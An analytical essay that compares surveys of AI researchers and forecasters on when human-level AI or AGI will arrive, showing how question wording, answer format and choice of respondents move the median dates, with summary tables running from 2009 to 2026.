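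Changing the answer format from fixed probabilities to fixed years doubles the wait for an even chance of HLMI, from 20 years to 40. Keeping fixed probabilities but asking about FAOL instead of HLMI lengthens the wait from 20 years to 70. With both changes, the median respondent stays well below 50% on every date the survey offered. A journalist who had seen only one cell of the table could report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2043 (top left), or that they think it 90% likely that some jobs will still be beyond machines in 2073 (bottom right).

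Grace published the same four medians for 2016, and the pattern was similar. Among people who supplied years, the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance 20 years ahead was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. This thousandfold ratio exaggerates the difference, because 0.01% is probably just a way of writing "practically none".

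These medians differ from the published aggregates because the aggregates average probabilities across people and merge the two formats. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%, but the mean was 54.6%, so the average curve crosses 50% sooner, at 34 years. Merging the formats matters a lot for FAOL, since it combines people who said 70 years with people who put the probability at barely 10% by year 50.

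Another weakness of the FAOL aggregate is that respondents in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities for dates after 2073. Their contribution to the 2116 figure therefore comes from extending fitted curves more than 40 years past their last answer. These curves must eventually approach 100%, even for respondents who think full automation will never happen.

Respondents are also divided on FAOL. Adamczewski plotted the values of individual respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average of 50% in 2116 therefore combines opposing views, and few respondents would themselves put the probability near 50% for that year.

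### Whether to pool the two questions

Adamczewski proposed treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and merging the answers. Because more people answered the HLMI question, the method resamples the FAOL answers until both sets count equally, then takes the median of all the curves. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

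The argument for pooling is mostly about how readers use the results. One headline number will spread whatever the researchers do, and if they publish two, people can choose the one that suits them. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Seven articles is a tiny sample, but the researchers' own reporting has also favoured HLMI. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) gave that year's HLMI date and remarked that it was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers.

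Adamczewski also has a good argument that merging different questions is legitimate. The team already merges the two answer formats, even though their results differ by a factor of two, and nobody insists on a separate headline result for each.

Unlike the answer formats, which undoubtedly ask about the same event, HLMI and FAOL may describe different events. If respondents took "task" narrowly, 2047 and 2116 are forecasts of different events, and the pooled date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. The equal weighting is also a choice, and a different one would move the pooled date by decades. Pooling also hides how much the answer depends on the question, which is the most informative result of the comparison. The pooled range looks fairly precise, with 55 years between the 20% and 80% dates, but much of that apparent precision comes from using medians, which give little weight to extreme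 answers. With the team's usual averaging, the same range runs from 2031 to 2110 for HLMI and from 2051 to 2843 for FAOL.

Adamczewski was only moderately confident that pooling was an improvement. A reader who wants to know what AI researchers think will learn more from seeing both dates with their definitions than from one pooled date in between.

### Which question is closer to AGI

Many people who quote these surveys want a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which neither question mentions. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a system that can do more or less anything a person can do with their mind. Going by the wording alone, the question about "every task" is closer to that description.

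However, whether HLMI or FAOL is the better stand-in for AGI depends on what respondents had in mind. If they pictured tasks as short, well-defined assignments, their HLMI could be a machine that completes every such assignment but can't do an AI researcher's job. Most people who worry about AGI would say that such a machine falls short of it, because much of their worry is about systems that can take over AI research. In that case FAOL is the better stand-in, and the date to quote is 2116, or "perhaps never", given how heavily that figure relies on extrapolation. If FAOL respondents were instead thinking of obstacles that have little to do with ability, such as employers' reluctance, HLMI is the better stand-in.

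Another result from the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. The team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated at a constant rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But Grace and colleagues call this a very rough estimate, and no fixed share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do all human work; speech recognition, for example, could reach it decades before any machine could run a hospital.

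## Comparing surveys that define the threshold differently

Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040, and respondents to the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, put it at 2061. The definition changed from "most human professions" to "every task", but the surveys also had different respondents, years, answer formats and ways of combining the answers, and any of these could move the date by a decade. Neither team randomly assigned people to one definition or the other, so the best evidence comes from surveys that happened to change one of these things and keep most of the others the same.

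### The old definition, put to new people

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports a survey that Toby Walsh ran in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI almost word for word. The respondents were authors from two general AI conferences, robotics researchers, and readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write about the news.

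| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh had guessed that researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's sample, and their forecasts were about two decades later. The non-experts came closest to that sample's forecast of 2040.

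Walsh's AI experts gave the same year as the 2016 AI Impacts survey, although Walsh's threshold is much easier. Both groups of respondents had published at leading AI conferences, and in 2023 Grace's team found that the choice of conference made almost no difference to the HLMI date. Walsh used only the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier answers. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, people asked in that format gave a median wait of 40 years, or 2056. On the fairest available comparison, therefore, the easier threshold has the later date. This suggests that the 21-year gap between the dates in the two earlier surveys had more to do with who answered than with the definition.

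A difference of five years means little here, because Walsh offered only a short list of answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never. Nobody answered 2061. Walsh got that figure by interpolating between 2050 and 2075. (A coarser list can make comparison nearly impossible. In a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, which Walsh describes, 67.5% of 80 senior AI researchers expected superintelligence in "more than 25 years", an answer that covers both 2045 and 2500.)

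The order of the questions may have mattered too. Walsh's respondents first marked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. Thinking about particular jobs may have made HLMI seem further off, as it may have for respondents to the FAOL question.

The occupation lists also offer a clue to what respondents thought HLMI was. The median non-expert marked 37 of the 70 occupations, a majority, as at risk by about 2037, and gave a similar date, 2039, for machines that can do most professions. The median AI expert marked 33, only three short of a majority, but gave 2061. The experts were probably picturing something more demanding than the literal definition, perhaps a single machine with general human ability. Their answers don't contradict each other, though, because the 70 occupations are not a representative sample and a job can be at risk before a machine does it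 as well as a person.

All three groups answered the same questions in the same weeks, so wording cannot explain why the experts' dates were more than 20 years later than the non-experts'. But the non-experts had just read an article that described a program beating top poker players and then discussed the automation of jobs, so they were not a sample of the public.

### Several thresholds for the same people

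Another way to keep the respondents constant is to ask each of them about more than one threshold. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) did this with 21 people at an AGI conference in March 2009. Müller and Bostrom report its 50% dates as 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam (for children of about nine), 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize, a range of only 15 years.

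The experts disagreed about the order of the milestones, although the medians suggest one. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, reports that one expert expected Nobel-level work to be easier than the Turing test, because a scientist does not have to fake human irrationality. Another thought that a program might pass the school exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a child. The only part of the order that all the experts agreed on was that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones.

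AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes several problems with the survey's dates. The researchers asked for a "best guess" where later surveys asked for a 50% date, and at least one participant seems to have meant something other than a 50% date. "Turing test" was ambiguous, and the researchers told participants who asked about it to imagine a conversation of an hour, not five minutes. People who attend an AGI conference are also likely to be unusually optimistic about AGI.

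Even so, the 2040 estimate for passing a Turing test matches the year that Müller and Bostrom's AGI group gave for HLMI in 2012. An AI that passes a Turing test need not be able to do most jobs, so HLMI ought to come later. A sample of 21 people is too small to settle anything, but we would expect this match if members of this community had a single date in mind for human-level AI and gave it regardless of the exact threshold.

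*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), a larger survey, found that forecasts differed greatly between thresholds. It collected 164 complete responses at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Each threshold was a share of all the tasks that people are currently paid to do, and respondents estimated when AI could feasibly do that share at least as well as a typical human. Some questions allowed many specialised systems to cover the tasks between them, while others required one broadly capable system.

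| Share of paid tasks | Median wait for a 50% chance, many systems | Median wait for a 50% chance, one system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2051) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

Respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as reaching 90%. Requiring a single system made much less difference. It added seven and a half years at 90% and nothing at 99%, or about six years if one uses the combined probability curves instead of the median answers. Whether HLMI has to be one machine had sharply divided Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but it changed the forecasts of most people in this survey by less than a decade.

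The gap between the 90% and 99% answers may look larger than it would have if different people had answered each question. Respondents saw the thresholds in ascending order, and anyone who has just written "25 years" for 90% will naturally write a bigger number for 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left out answers of more than 5,000 years, which they treated as "never". Fifteen people gave such answers for the 99% thresholds and only five to eight for the others, so including them would have widened the gap. As in 2012–13, people at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two general conferences.

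AI Impacts' list of HLMI polls gives a single 50% date for this survey, 2074. That date matches the combined curve for the hardest threshold, one system that does 99% of tasks. The list omits the 2043 date that the same people gave for 90% of tasks.

### A looser definition with almost the same date

If the wait for a 90% threshold is half as long as the wait for 99%, replacing "every task" with "more than 90% of tasks" should bring the HLMI date forward by decades. The closest thing to a test is the survey Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019 among authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences Grace's team had used in 2016.

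Zhang and colleagues used a definition that is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. It exempts up to a tenth of economically relevant tasks, takes the median paid worker as the standard and does not require machines to be cheaper. The aggregate forecast of the 289 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method to make the two surveys comparable. Like Grace's team, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but they then took the median shape and scale parameters of the curves instead of averaging the probabilities. This gave 2058 for the stricter definition, two years earlier than the date for the looser one. The difference between the two sets of forecasts was not statistically significant.

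This near-null result counts against the view that surveys disagree because their definitions differ. It has two main explanations. AI researchers may give their date for human-level AI in general without considering each part of the definition. Or they may have come to expect slower progress between 2016 and 2019, which would have cancelled out the effect of an easier threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 2016 respondents with the original wording, and found some evidence of growing pessimism. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. If everyone's views had shifted by the same 14 years, then in 2019 the strict definition would have given a date of about 2072 (2058 + 14), and the looser definition would have made it about 12 years earlier.

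But with so few respondents, the shift from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant. The strict wording also produced almost the same date in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, so researchers would have had to become much more pessimistic and then recover within six years. The 2019 respondents didn't seem pessimistic about particular tasks either. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 answers, calculated the same way, gave 2059. The simpler explanation is that few respondents paid much attention to the difference between "every task" and "more than 90%".

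Zhang and colleagues mention the assumption of undisrupted science only for the people they recontacted. If the new respondents did not see it, they may have allowed for wars and recessions and so given later dates, which would hide part of the effect of the looser definition.

The two results are easier to reconcile if people judge a threshold mainly by comparing it with others, because respondents in 2018 saw several thresholds together and those in 2019 saw one. Similarly, someone asked how long it takes to learn almost all of Russian grammar will probably give much the same answer as someone else asked about all of it, but a person asked both questions will say that learning all of it takes a few years longer.

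The answer format had a large effect, even though each person saw only one version. In 2019, people in the fixed-probabilities format predicted waits 57% shorter than people in the fixed-years format (17 years instead of 40, for example). Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted waits 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the format and other features of the survey.

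### Definitions that leave out physical work

Several recent forecasts cover only work that does not need a body, so a lack of capable robots cannot delay the date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes one such survey by AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. It added the word "cognitive" to the AI Impacts definition, so HLMI had to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

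AI Digest's date of 2030 is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts date of 2047 from a little over a year before, but the added word "cognitive" probably explains only some of the difference. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and its respondents were already interested in fast AI progress and its dangers. Epoch AI found that 73% of them claimed some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less, and that three-quarters put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI above 10%. Epoch AI also printed the definition without "cognitive" and remarked that it seemed to include robotics, so its readers saw the 2030 date attached to a harder threshold than the one respondents were asked about.

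The same people forecast a list of events for 2025, which makes it possible to check their judgement over a short period. On tests of AI ability they did well:

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human reference solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
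| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

They did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

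The AI Futures Project wrote that the accurate test forecasts would "naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. That inference is naive because respondents with later HLMI dates forecast 2025 just as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans*, which has the same "every cognitive task" wording, stood at April 2028 in July 2026.

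A much later date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with a group of superforecasters. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, most of these earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026 on AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

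- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

It is hard to say whether this is stricter than HLMI. A 90th-percentile professional is a higher standard than the typical human or the median worker. On the other hand, the definition exempts all physical work and a tenth of the rest, and AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas this allows them to be five times dearer. The system also has to be on sale, so one that a company keeps for its own use does not count. (A footnote on the same page describes the threshold as "top human performance", which is stricter again.)

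The institute gave panelists a question in two parts: how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The institute's own heading shortens this to a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", but that year applies only if AGI arrives this century. The chance of AGI by 2050 is

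P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Experts gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, so an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). They gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between the two, so their overall median is about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall chance by that year is 40%.

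If a vote resolves the question, the institute doesn't have to decide whether AGI has arrived, but panelists have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the others will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

The institute made a worse mistake with votes in an earlier round, when it asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and published the average answers as the scenarios' probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording. Respondents to the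 AGI question give the probability of a majority, which avoids this mistake.

Superforecasters now think AGI is more likely by mid-century than they did in 2022, when the institute ran an earlier tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they then gave about a 21% chance by 2050, with AGI counted as having arrived once the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed it. The newer forecast is 40% by 2047, with a majority vote deciding instead. The increase probably reflects recent progress, but the new rule may have contributed too.

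The panel's dates may still be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. For example, panelists in the 2026 LEAP round forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Underestimating software progress in 2026 is a reason to put less trust in a forecast for the 2050s, though it does not prove that forecast wrong.

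The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives by far the earliest date. Its threshold is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them expect AI to reach this threshold in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI itself.

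This forecast comes from six colleagues who share a model of AI progress, and it concerns only one occupation, so treating it as a new HLMI estimate to compare with 2047 would be a mistake. The two forecasts still conflict after allowing for their different definitions. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected machines to replace AI researchers after HLMI, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen early and think automated researchers would then speed up the automation of other occupations.

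The table below puts the dates side by side. The researchers combined answers in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source | Threshold | Respondents | Asked | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | Third-grade exam; Turing test; Nobel-level research | 21 AGI conference attendees | 2009 | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Four expert groups (170 replies) | 2012–13 | 2040 |
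| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 259 AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
| Walsh | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 200 AI experts; 548 non-experts | 2017 | 2061; 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks (many systems) | 164 conference attendees | 2018 | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 289 AI researchers | 2019 | 2060 |
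| Zhang and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 49 respondents from 2016 | 2019 | 2076 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 1,714 AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every occupation (FAOL) | 774 AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
| Binksmith and colleagues | Every cognitive task, better and more cheaply than workers | Up to 421 self-selected forecasters | 2024–25 | 2030 |
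| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | LEAP experts | 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same | LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research only | The six authors | 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
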